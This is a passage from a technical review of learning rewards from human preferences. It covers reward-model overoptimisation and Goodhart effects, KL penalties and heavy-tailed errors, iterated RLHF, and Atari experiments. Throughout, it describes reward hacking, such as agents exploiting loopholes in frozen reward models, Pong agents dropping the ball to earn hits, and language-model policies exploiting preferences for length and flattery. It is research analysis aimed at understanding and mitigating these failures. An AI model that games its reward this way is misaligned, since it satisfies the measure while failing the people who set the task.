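Bowling is only weak evidence that adding praise to a far-sighted agent's reward helps, because Deep TAMER averaged about 180 there without using the game's reward or learning long-run values. Skiing is more informative, because the agent scored higher than the label-predicting network did when that network alone chose the actions. Learning from the combined reward therefore added something the labels didn't contain.

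In further tests in Bowling, labels on actions alone did almost as well as labels on actions and states together, while labels on states alone weren't enough for a high score. With a single output branch instead of ten, the average score fell below the human expert's and varied more.

Xiao and colleagues suggested turning the network's output into a potential-based reward. Its estimate of how good a state is could serve as Φ(s), with Φ set to 0 when the game ends. If the network stayed fixed, moving back and forth between two good states would bring no lasting gain, and errors in the labels could slow learning without changing which policy is best.

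## Accurate values for a wrong reward model

Reward models make mistakes, especially about behaviour that their labels don't cover. An agent that searches for high reward tends to end up with the behaviour that the reward model overrates most. The agent's value function can then predict the reward model's output correctly while the true score collapses.

### Why optimisation selects errors

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward (best-of-n sampling). The true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation to each, so the predicted rewards have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's predicted reward is about 3.5 higher than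 an average answer's.

Only half of that advantage is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula

expected true advantage = predicted advantage × Var(true) / [ Var(true) + Var(error) ]

The errors average zero over all the answers, but they are positive on average among the winners. When the error and the true reward have equal variance, about 1.8 of the winner's predicted advantage of 3.5 is real. If the error had four times the variance of the true reward, the predicted advantage would be 5.6, and only 1.1 of it would be real.

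Taking a maximum inflates the targets in Q-learning for the same reason, but that error is in the predicted value, so experience can correct it. In this case, the agent receives the extra 1.8 from the reward model every time it gives that answer. A value function that predicts 3.5 is therefore accurate, and more training won't lower its prediction. Halving every predicted reward would lower the prediction to the true 1.8, but the same answer would still score highest.

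Under this formula, the winner's true reward keeps rising with the number of candidates, though more slowly than the predicted reward. It can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern. The table gives the winner's average true reward for three error patterns. In the second, the error is 10 for a random 1% of answers and 0 for the rest, which gives it almost the same variance as the normal error. In the third, the overrated 1% are all bad answers, with a true reward of −2 and a predicted reward of 8.

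| Candidates | Normal error | Rare large error, unrelated to quality | Rare large error on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.50 | −2.00 |

In the second pattern, the true reward dips once the candidates probably include an overrated answer. It recovers when they include several, because the program then picks the best of those. In the third pattern, there is nothing good to pick, and the true reward falls to −2 while the winner's predicted reward climbs from 2.2 to 6.0 to 8.0.

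### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An agent that has found a large error can then still find a much larger, rarer one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold for predicted reward rises, the answers above it end up no better on average than all answers, because almost all of their predicted advantage is error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true reward of those answers rises without limit, provided that true reward has no upper bound. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

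Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalising the trained policy π for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Heavy tails defeat this penalty. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100 just 1% of the time gains at least about 1 in average predicted reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 0.1% of cases gains as much, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. By going further into the tail, a policy can obtain any gain it likes at almost no cost. If the probability were e⁻ˣ instead, the same two policies would have KL divergences of 0.94 and 0.99, so rarer errors would bring no discount.

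Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. A targeted search for high-scoring inputs found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines other researchers observed to dependence between error and quality, as in the last column of the table.

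### The curves of 2022

Human labels were too expensive for measuring those declines precisely, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

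best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

PPO: R = d (α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α / 2β, where it reaches α² / 4β, so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the maximum score. This formula was chosen using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it later predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

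They attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy will then write answers that are longer than is helpful. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds flattery and made-up reasoning to the list and treats them as errors that a policy exploits together.

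*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The fit uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is not firmly established.

The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K allow a gain roughly proportional to

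√( min{ ln M, K } )

The derivation treats the task as a choice among independent, normally distributed rewards, with comparisons as the only information about them. Once K passes about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, they provide no more information for further optimisation to use. More data helps very slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score across dataset sizes. It still explained about 95% when labels were sampled randomly using the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. Random labelling error therefore seems not to change the general shape of the relationship. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root.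 The law describes only the height of the peak, not the fall beyond it. Neither study used human labels.

### Fresh agents on finished reward models

An agent trained alongside its reward model can behave well even if the model is badly wrong about situations the agent no longer visits. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for such errors by freezing trained reward models and training new, randomly initialised agents on them. Ibarz and colleagues had done the same on a smaller scale in Atari games. A simulated labeller supplied the comparisons for training the reward models, choosing by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward.

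The first environment was HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, while the original agent trained for between 1 and 8 million steps. For each amount of training, the researchers produced ten reward models and trained five fresh agents on each. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance but made the fresh agents perform worse. The paper presents this result as average learning curves, not as a count of failures.

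McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data became one-sided. When an original agent trained for longer between rounds of labelling, it soon ran well, so most of its clips showed good running. The reward model then had few examples of the transition from bad running to good, where a fresh agent has to start.

The second environment was a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Over 20 runs, some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The original agents had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the labels hardly constrained the reward model's predictions for the outer one. The model predicted spuriously high rewards for some outer cells, and fresh agents went there.

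Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this grid. Every fresh agent then did at least as well as its original, while the originals performed about the same as before. The five networks' predictions were similar where they had data and wrong in different ways elsewhere, so averaging flattened the spurious peaks. Averaging would not have removed an error that all five shared, such as one in the labels.

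Reward models don't always fail this test. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), fresh agents usually did slightly worse than the originals on a two-legged walking task, but some did better on a four-legged one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) started with flawed hand-written rewards and used preferences to learn corrections. Fresh agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, blood-glucose management and pandemic policy. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a reward model that supports good behaviour after one amount of optimisation may fail after more.

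### Retraining the policy and the reward model in turn

The obvious response is to collect new labels on whatever the policy now does, refit the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help if every refit restores the original α and β. Splitting a distance d into k rounds of d/k gives

k × (d/k) [ α − β ln(d/k) ] = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the gain over a single round is β d ln k. The loss from independent random error, which they place in α, stays the same.

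Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small language models and a gold model as the labeller. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round's policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tested. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, partly because their answers had become less varied.

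Retraining can also sustain the problem. A policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the next batch of labels then comes mostly from there. The refit corrects those predictions, but by then the policy is moving towards other answers that the labels don't cover. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A policy that anticipated the response would maximise

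r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩

where r is the current predicted reward for answer y to prompt x. The vector I describes how training on that answer would shift the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction of shift that would most increase the policy's average reward. The second term is negative for an answer whose label would teach the reward model to pay less. Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy pursues overrated answers as if the overrating would last.

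The remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, puts an approximation of the missing term back:

r − γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²

Here U is the true reward, γ sets the strength of the correction (it is not the discount factor), and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the predicted reward is to the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward model has one parameter, w = 2, and predicts wy for an action y, so ‖∇r‖² is y². Action 3 has a predicted reward of 6 and a true reward of 1; for action 1 they are 2 and 1.5. Standard training prefers action 3. With γ = 0.1, the corrected scores are 6 − 0.1 × 5 × 9 = 1.5 for action 3 and 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.95 for action 1, so the correction favors action 1.

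In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small reward network, standard training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The correction used the true reward, which is unavailable in practice. Two simpler changes, using a larger reward network and keeping all past data instead of the latest 50 samples, each largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping 500 samples did not reliably prevent it. These results agree with those of Wolf and colleagues on pooling labels, and suggest that collapse is a risk mainly when the reward model is too small or no longer fits earlier data.

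Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a second model as the labeller. In blind comparisons on 817 questions, a third model preferred the corrected version to the standard one in 63.2% of the cases that weren't ties. The corrected version had an advantage over standard training because it consulted the labeller while choosing among candidate answers. A practical version, which infers overrating from the change in predictions between successive refits, won 54.6%, with ties on 374 questions. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller difference may not be repeatable. Both versions depend on the labels being right, so neither would have penalised the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

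### Telling the two errors apart

As in the corridor, comparing the forecast with the earned return and the true score separates reward error from value error. In the best-of-100 case with reward errors on bad answers, an accurate value function would forecast 6.0, the program would earn 6.0, and the true score would be −0.35. There is no value error here because the forecast equals the earned return.

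The design of some experiments separates reward model errors from value function errors. Best-of-n sampling has no value function, so the declines that Gao and colleagues measured with it are due to the reward model alone. In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues computed the fresh agents' policies directly from the learned reward, without learned value estimates. The HalfCheetah result is harder to interpret. A fresh agent with a low true score may have found an error in the learned reward and be earning a high learned reward, or it may have failed to optimise the learned reward. In the second case, an inaccurate critic could be part of the cause.

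Both errors can occur together when a refit changes the reward under an agent that is already exploiting it. Take the five-cell corridor with the stray 0.3 per step, and an agent that pushes against the wall in cell 1. New labels reduce the stray reward to 0.2. Pushing is then worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0, still more than the 1.42 for walking to the goal, but the critic's estimate is out of date:

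| Moment | Critic's forecast | Return earned under the learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Just after the refit | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After the critic has adapted | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Recomputing the rewards in a replay buffer after each refit doesn't prevent this. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a DQN agent that recomputes them with a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences, and McKinney and colleagues did the same. The old value estimates remain in the network and feed into the next targets. In the corridor, further training removes that value error, but the agent keeps pushing against the wall.

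## What the Atari experiments with human preferences found

Atari games are useful for testing these explanations because each game has a true score that can be hidden from the agent. Researchers can train one agent on human comparisons, another on comparisons made by a program that reads the score, and a third on the score itself. If only the agent trained on human comparisons does badly, the human judgements are the likely cause. If the agent trained on the program's comparisons also does badly, the problem is in learning a reward from a limited number of comparisons, or in how the agent trains on that reward.

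### Human labels, simulated labels and the true score

Christiano and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent in seven games. For each game, contractors played for five minutes and then compared 5,500 pairs of clips, which took about five hours at three to five seconds a pair. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore anything outside it. For the simulated labels, the program picked the clip with more points or called a tie. The published curves average three runs for simulated labels and for the true score, but each game had only one run with human labels, so luck could explain a difference in any single game.

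With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or nearly matched those trained on the true score in Beamrider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they got close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. The simulated labels contained no errors, so mislabelling can't explain the shortfall.

Human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels gave results similar to about 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected three causes, which they didn't test separately: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

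In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the actor-critic algorithm learned little from the score. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Their labels therefore acted as reward shaping, though without the guarantee of potential-based shaping that the optimal policy stays the same.

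### A reward that keeps changing

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had worked on similar problems before, because the reward changes every time the reward model is refitted. They judged these algorithms to be more stable, but didn't test this against a Q-learning agent. A2C, the algorithm they used for Atari, also learns a value function by bootstrapping. But it learns only from fresh experience, so it avoids off-policy learning, which is one part of the deadly triad.

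The experiments also hid the end of each game from the agent, because an ending reveals something about the task. The agent played one endless game, and the simulated labels replaced most endings with a penalty that it had to learn. In an endless task, it also does no harm to add a constant to every reward, like the stray 0.3 per step that kept the corridor agent away from its goal.

Collecting labels throughout training proved important. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the simulated labels at the start, using an untrained agent's play. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the same rally went on endlessly.

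A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so the reward model is probably trained on clips with many missed balls and very few winning shots. If the model learns −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an endless rally has a return of 0, the highest possible. A value function that predicts 0 for the rally is correct, so the error is in the reward model.

### Nine games with a Q-learning agent

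In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a descendant of DQN, the kind of agent that the earlier experiment had avoided. It learned Q-values from a replay buffer, so it combined all three elements of the deadly triad. It also used a target network and double Q-learning to limit errors in those values. Whenever the agent drew a batch from the buffer, it recomputed the rewards with the current reward model.

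The nine games were the earlier seven without Space Invaders, plus three games in which an agent must explore for a long time to score well: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Most versions of the agent first learned to imitate a few games played by an expert. Training then lasted 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed during each round and could be corrected afterwards, so the value network had to adapt to a long series of slightly different rewards.

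The largest label budget was 6,800 comparisons. Of these, 500 were collected before training and the rest during training, at a rate that fell to about an eleventh of its initial value by the end. The labelled clips covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. A program supplied the labels in most experiments, but contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled one set of runs.

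Adding preferences improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where it greatly reduced performance unless the program also added labels that favoured the expert's clips over the agent's. Agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. Without demonstrations, they made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Contractors' labels worked better than simulated ones in Beamrider, about equally well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

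### Four possible causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues considered four explanations for a poor result. The reward model might not fit the labels, the agent might fail to maximise the learned reward, the labellers might make mistakes, or they might want something other than a high game score. Only the first two can apply to simulated labels.

To check how well the reward model fit the labels, the researchers compared its loss with the lowest loss the labels allow. The loss on a tie is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so this minimum depends on the share of ties. The model's loss was fairly close to the minimum in four games, 50 to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times as high in Enduro.

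The Enduro figure looks worse than it is. The game awards points almost continuously, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a point, and the program ranks one higher where a person would see a tie. The usual allowance for random answers may also have raised the ratio. It caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so the loss on a clear preference is at least −ln 0.95 = 0.05 even when the prediction is right. If 5% of pairs were ties, a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.083, which is 2.4 times the minimum of 0.035 calculated without the allowance.

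Ibarz and colleagues checked the fit more directly by adding up the learned reward and the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotting one against the other. With simulated labels, the plotted totals lay reasonably close to a straight line in most games, especially over the longer stretches. They therefore ruled out poor fit as the general explanation.

The researchers noted one weakness that correct labels don't fix. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100, so the reward model has to infer the size of a reward from chains of comparisons. In Seaquest, a submarine earns far more by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies, but the comparisons didn't convey how much more. The agent never learned to surface. The penalty for ending the game was small, and the time saved by staying down let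 it shoot more enemies.

An unstable value function would show up as a failure to maximise the learned reward, the possible cause of low scores that was tested least directly. If the labels are correct and the reward model fits well, this is the cause that remains. However, the agent could also fail to maximise the learned reward because it never explored enough to find it, which seems to explain the lack of progress in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations.

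Comparing the agent with the same algorithm trained on the true reward gives some idea of how much performance was lost overall. The agent with learned rewards scored 35,000 in Hero, against 106,000 with the true reward, and 85 in Breakout, against 310. But it did better in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500). Ibarz and colleagues warned that the comparison wasn't fair, since the true reward gave feedback on every step. It also doesn't separate the reward model's errors from the value function's.

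### Mistakes and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the contractors' error rate at 5 to 10%. They tested the effect of such errors by varying the simulated labeller's error rate. Rates of 5 to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rewards in that game are rare, which may explain its sensitivity. If only 5% of the 6,800 pairs contain any points, only 340 comparisons are informative. A labeller who errs on 10% of all pairs would get 306 of those right. If a mistake on an empty pair means choosing one clip instead of calling a tie, the labeller would also produce 646 preferences between clips with no points. These preferences follow no consistent pattern, but a neural network can still fit some of them. The allowance for random answers covers wrong labels only up to about 5%.

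Other labels were wrong only when judged by the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which did not reduce the true reward. The agent became passive, since an agent that attempts little rarely dies. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Christiano and colleagues' guide to Breakout had listed hitting the ball before breaking the blocks, which shows how easily this preference can arise.

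Labellers also tried to help the agent explore by favouring clips in which it seemed to head somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to help in the games that need exploration, but it created what they called "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour because the approach alone earned reward. The same labelling habit probably explains the good result in Beamrider, so it isn't always harmful.

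The reward models trained on contractors' labels failed to track the true score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the same three games where agents with human labels did clearly worse. In Qbert, people missed small differences, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still tracked the score closely over 1,000 steps. This is a reason not to judge a reward model only by its accuracy on short clips.

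These results suggest that systematic differences between human preferences and the game score mattered more than random error. At the error rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed, simulated mistakes did little harm in Pong or Breakout, so mistakes alone probably don't explain the weaker results with human feedback in those games. In Montezuma's Revenge, both causes contributed. The two can't be separated exactly, because the observed error rate would include deliberate choices, such as punishing a death, if any departure from the game score counted as a mistake.

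### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This happened even though a finished reward model should make learning easier and choosing the best run favoured the frozen models further.

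In the single run plotted for each of these three games, the reward the agents collected from the learned reward model rises while the game score falls sharply. The agents had found loopholes in the learned reward, some of which depended on its imprecise timing. The rising curve shows the return the agents actually earned from the model, not the value function's prediction, so the collapse looks like a result of errors in the learned reward.

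New labels usually closed such loopholes. When an agent began to exploit one, the behaviour appeared in its clips, labellers marked it down, and the next reward model no longer gave it a high reward. When labels arrived during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score. The learned reward rose during these drops, which were most common when labels were noisy.

Contractors supplied labels about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, whereas the program that simulated labels did so every 100,000 steps. An agent trained on human labels could therefore exploit an error about twelve times as long before new labels corrected it. This delay might explain part of the difference in results between human and simulated labels, even if the labels were equally good.

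Continued labelling worked against loopholes, but it can't fix the failures in Pong and Breakout, because the labellers intended to give the rewards that caused them. A person who thinks hitting the ball matters most will keep rewarding hits, however often the agent drops the ball to get another one.

The frozen models' failures and the endless Pong rallies have related causes. In the Pong test, the labels came from a beginner and contained little information about good play. The frozen models had labels from a whole training run, but nobody could add labels for the new agent's behaviour. McKinney and colleagues later found the same weakness in simulated robots.

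### Whether value-based agents suffer more

A value network must relearn its estimates after each change in the reward, so Q-learning might be expected to suffer more from a learned reward than a policy-gradient method. Ibarz and colleagues published a comparison of their agent, without demonstrations, and the actor-critic agent (A3C) from the 2017 experiments:

| Game | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
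|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is better overall, and the two largest differences have little to do with learned rewards. A3C performs poorly in Enduro even when it receives the true score, because it rarely overtakes a car by chance. In Beamrider, the Q-learning agent with demonstrations scored only 5,170 on the true reward, about half of what A3C reached with labels. Replacing the true reward with a learned one lowered that agent's score modestly, to 4,100.

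Comparing the algorithms' robustness requires knowing how much each loses when a learned reward replaces the true one, with everything else held equal. The table has no true-reward scores, and the two experiments differed in many other ways. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, chose clips on which the three disagreed and kept only the latest 3,000 labels, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, chose clips at random and kept every label. Ibarz and colleagues' agent also did worse in Beamrider and Qbert with twice as many labels, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

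At most, this table shows that a Q-learning agent can learn from a changing reward model about as successfully as an actor-critic agent if it has the stabilising measures Ibarz and colleagues used. The Q-learning agent's labels were simulated, so the comparison doesn't test tolerance of human noise in particular. It also doesn't compare an algorithm that has a value function with one that lacks it, because A3C's critic is a value function.

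### Crowd labels on recorded games

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, reported the opposite of the earlier shortfall: labels from a crowd beat simulated ones in all five Atari games they tested. They collected 2,000 comparisons per game, each between two-second clips. Their agents learned offline, meaning from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any new ones. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three runs:

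| Game | True reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The advantage in Boxing, Enduro and Pong is much smaller than the variation between runs. The gap in Qbert is larger but, with three runs, could be due to chance. The difference is clear only in Breakout. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that the score doesn't reflect. In Breakout, two short clips often contain the same number of points, but a person can still tell which player is better placed.

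These labels were also cleaner than those in the earlier experiments. The labellers played each game for at least ten minutes and studied five comparisons that an expert had worked through. Yuan and colleagues discarded work that disagreed too often with a small set of expert labels. In a driving task, they measured the effect of these steps and found that agreement with experts rose to 98%. The Atari results therefore show what carefully filtered human labels can do, but are less informative about the effect of ordinary human noise.

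Offline training is also a less demanding test. The agent can't generate new behaviour that the reward model has never seen, and the algorithm Yuan and colleagues used, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings. Both limit the exploitation that ruined the runs with frozen reward models. In Pong, agents with either kind of label outscored those with the true reward, so the quality of the reward may not matter much there. Training an agent on the same recordings with meaningless rewards would have shown how much the recordings alone contribute.

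In the same study, Yuan and colleagues also compared algorithms outside Atari. They trained CQL and another offline method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot. On a scale where an expert scores 100, both scored above 95 with the true reward. With crowd labels and a simple reward network, IQL scored 87 and CQL only 2. CQL also scored 2 with simulated labels, so human noise wasn't responsible.

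A transformer-based reward model fitted to crowd labels for the same task reversed the order, with CQL scoring 53 and IQL 23. The result evidently depends on the combination of reward model and algorithm, so neither comparison shows that one way of learning values is generally more robust to learned rewards.

Studies outside Atari have also compared human and simulated feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study of learning from ratings, reports that simulated ratings worked slightly better than those of eight participants. People often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, but the difference in performance was small. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowd and simulated labels on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. They found that the two kinds of label can lead to similar performance without agreeing strongly on individual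 comparisons.

That finding fits the Qbert result, where people missed fine differences but the learned reward tracked the score over longer stretches. It also means that an error rate is a limited measure of harm, because a thousand disagreements over nearly equal clips may do less harm than a few dozen that consistently reward dropping the ball.

### Lower discounts where the estimates disagree

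In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method designed to limit the effect of reward errors on the value function. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game in five Atari games. The agents again learned from recordings.

The method trains several reward models and a value function for each. People judge the pairs of clips on which the value estimates differ most, because their answers are likely to affect the choice of policy. The final agent is then trained with a lower discount factor on the steps where the estimates differ most. In the standard settings, γ falls from 0.99 to 0.7 for the top 30% of steps in each batch.

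A lower discount factor reduces how far errors in value estimates spread. Suppose the estimated value of a state is 10 too high. After ten steps of bootstrapping, this error makes an earlier state's value 9.0 too high at γ = 0.99, but only 0.28 too high at γ = 0.7. Correct information about distant rewards shrinks just as quickly, so the method is less able to account for those rewards, where its estimates are least reliable.

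The method outscored four competitors in all five games. In Breakout it scored 257 points, against 154 for the next best, and in Qbert 13,535 against 8,294. Yang and colleagues attributed these results to the choice of questions and the lower discount, which they said reduced over-optimisation that noisy human labels had made worse.

The Atari results don't show how much each part of the method contributed. The experiments also had no agents trained on simulated labels or the true reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from tolerating human noise. In four simulated robot-arm tasks, Yang and colleagues varied only the lower discount factor, and 0.7 gave the best score in each. On the door-closing task, the score was 94.8 at 0.7 and 87.6 at 0.95. This suggests that the lower discount factor helps, at least on tasks for which the researchers had chosen its value.

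Even there, a better score doesn't show what caused the error. The value functions can disagree because their reward models differ or because the networks fitted the same kind of data differently, and lowering the discount factor limits the resulting error in both cases.

### The missing measurement

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. compared game scores and, in some runs, the reward collected from the reward model. Neither team reported how far the value function's predictions were from the returns that followed, so their results can reveal errors in the learned reward but can't show whether the value function was also wrong.

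A graph of the value estimates alone would not have filled the gap, because of how Ibarz and colleagues normalised rewards. Every 100,000 steps, they rescaled the reward model to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the labelled clips, so the same play earned a different reward as better play entered those clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment and considered it important for stability.

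Suppose the reward model recognises one kind of event, which happens on 1% of the steps in the labelled clips. After normalisation, a step with the event earns 0.50 more than a step without it. An agent that produces the event on 10% of its steps then averages 0.045 per step, which gives a discounted return of 4.5 at γ = 0.99. Later, the event happens on 5% of the steps in the labelled clips. The difference in reward shrinks to 0.23, the agent's average falls to 0.011 per step, and its discounted return falls to 1.1. An accurate value function would fall steeply even though the agent plays as well as before.

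The demonstrations distorted the values further. For states in the expert's games, an extra term in the training loss pushed the Q-value of the expert's action at least 1 above the others. True differences are often much smaller. If an agent earns 0.05 at every step, which is one standard deviation above the mean, its value is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, and delaying all of those rewards by one step lowers that value by only 0.05. The extra term made the agent follow the expert's example, but the Q-values were then no longer pure forecasts of reward.

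A proper test would compare the value network's forecasts, saved at regular intervals, with the discounted rewards that the same version of the reward model assigns as the current policy plays on.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind on real robots, in tasks where a person sometimes took over. The measure is the critic's estimate minus the return that followed, for stretches of poor behaviour within episodes that ended in success. HIL-SERL, an existing method, overestimated the return in all five tasks, by amounts ranging from 0.019 for picking up an object to 0.114 for inserting one.

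The suggested cause is that the reward for success spreads back to the robot's poor actions before the person stepped in. The critic then overrates behaviour that succeeded only because a person intervened. Since the comparison uses only successful episodes, the returns are probably higher than the robot would have earned on its own, so the true overestimate may be larger than the measured one. Human help can therefore cause value errors even when the reward for success is correct. However, the Atari agents learned from preferences rather than interventions, so this measurement doesn't show how large their value errors were.

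## Value functions in language-model training

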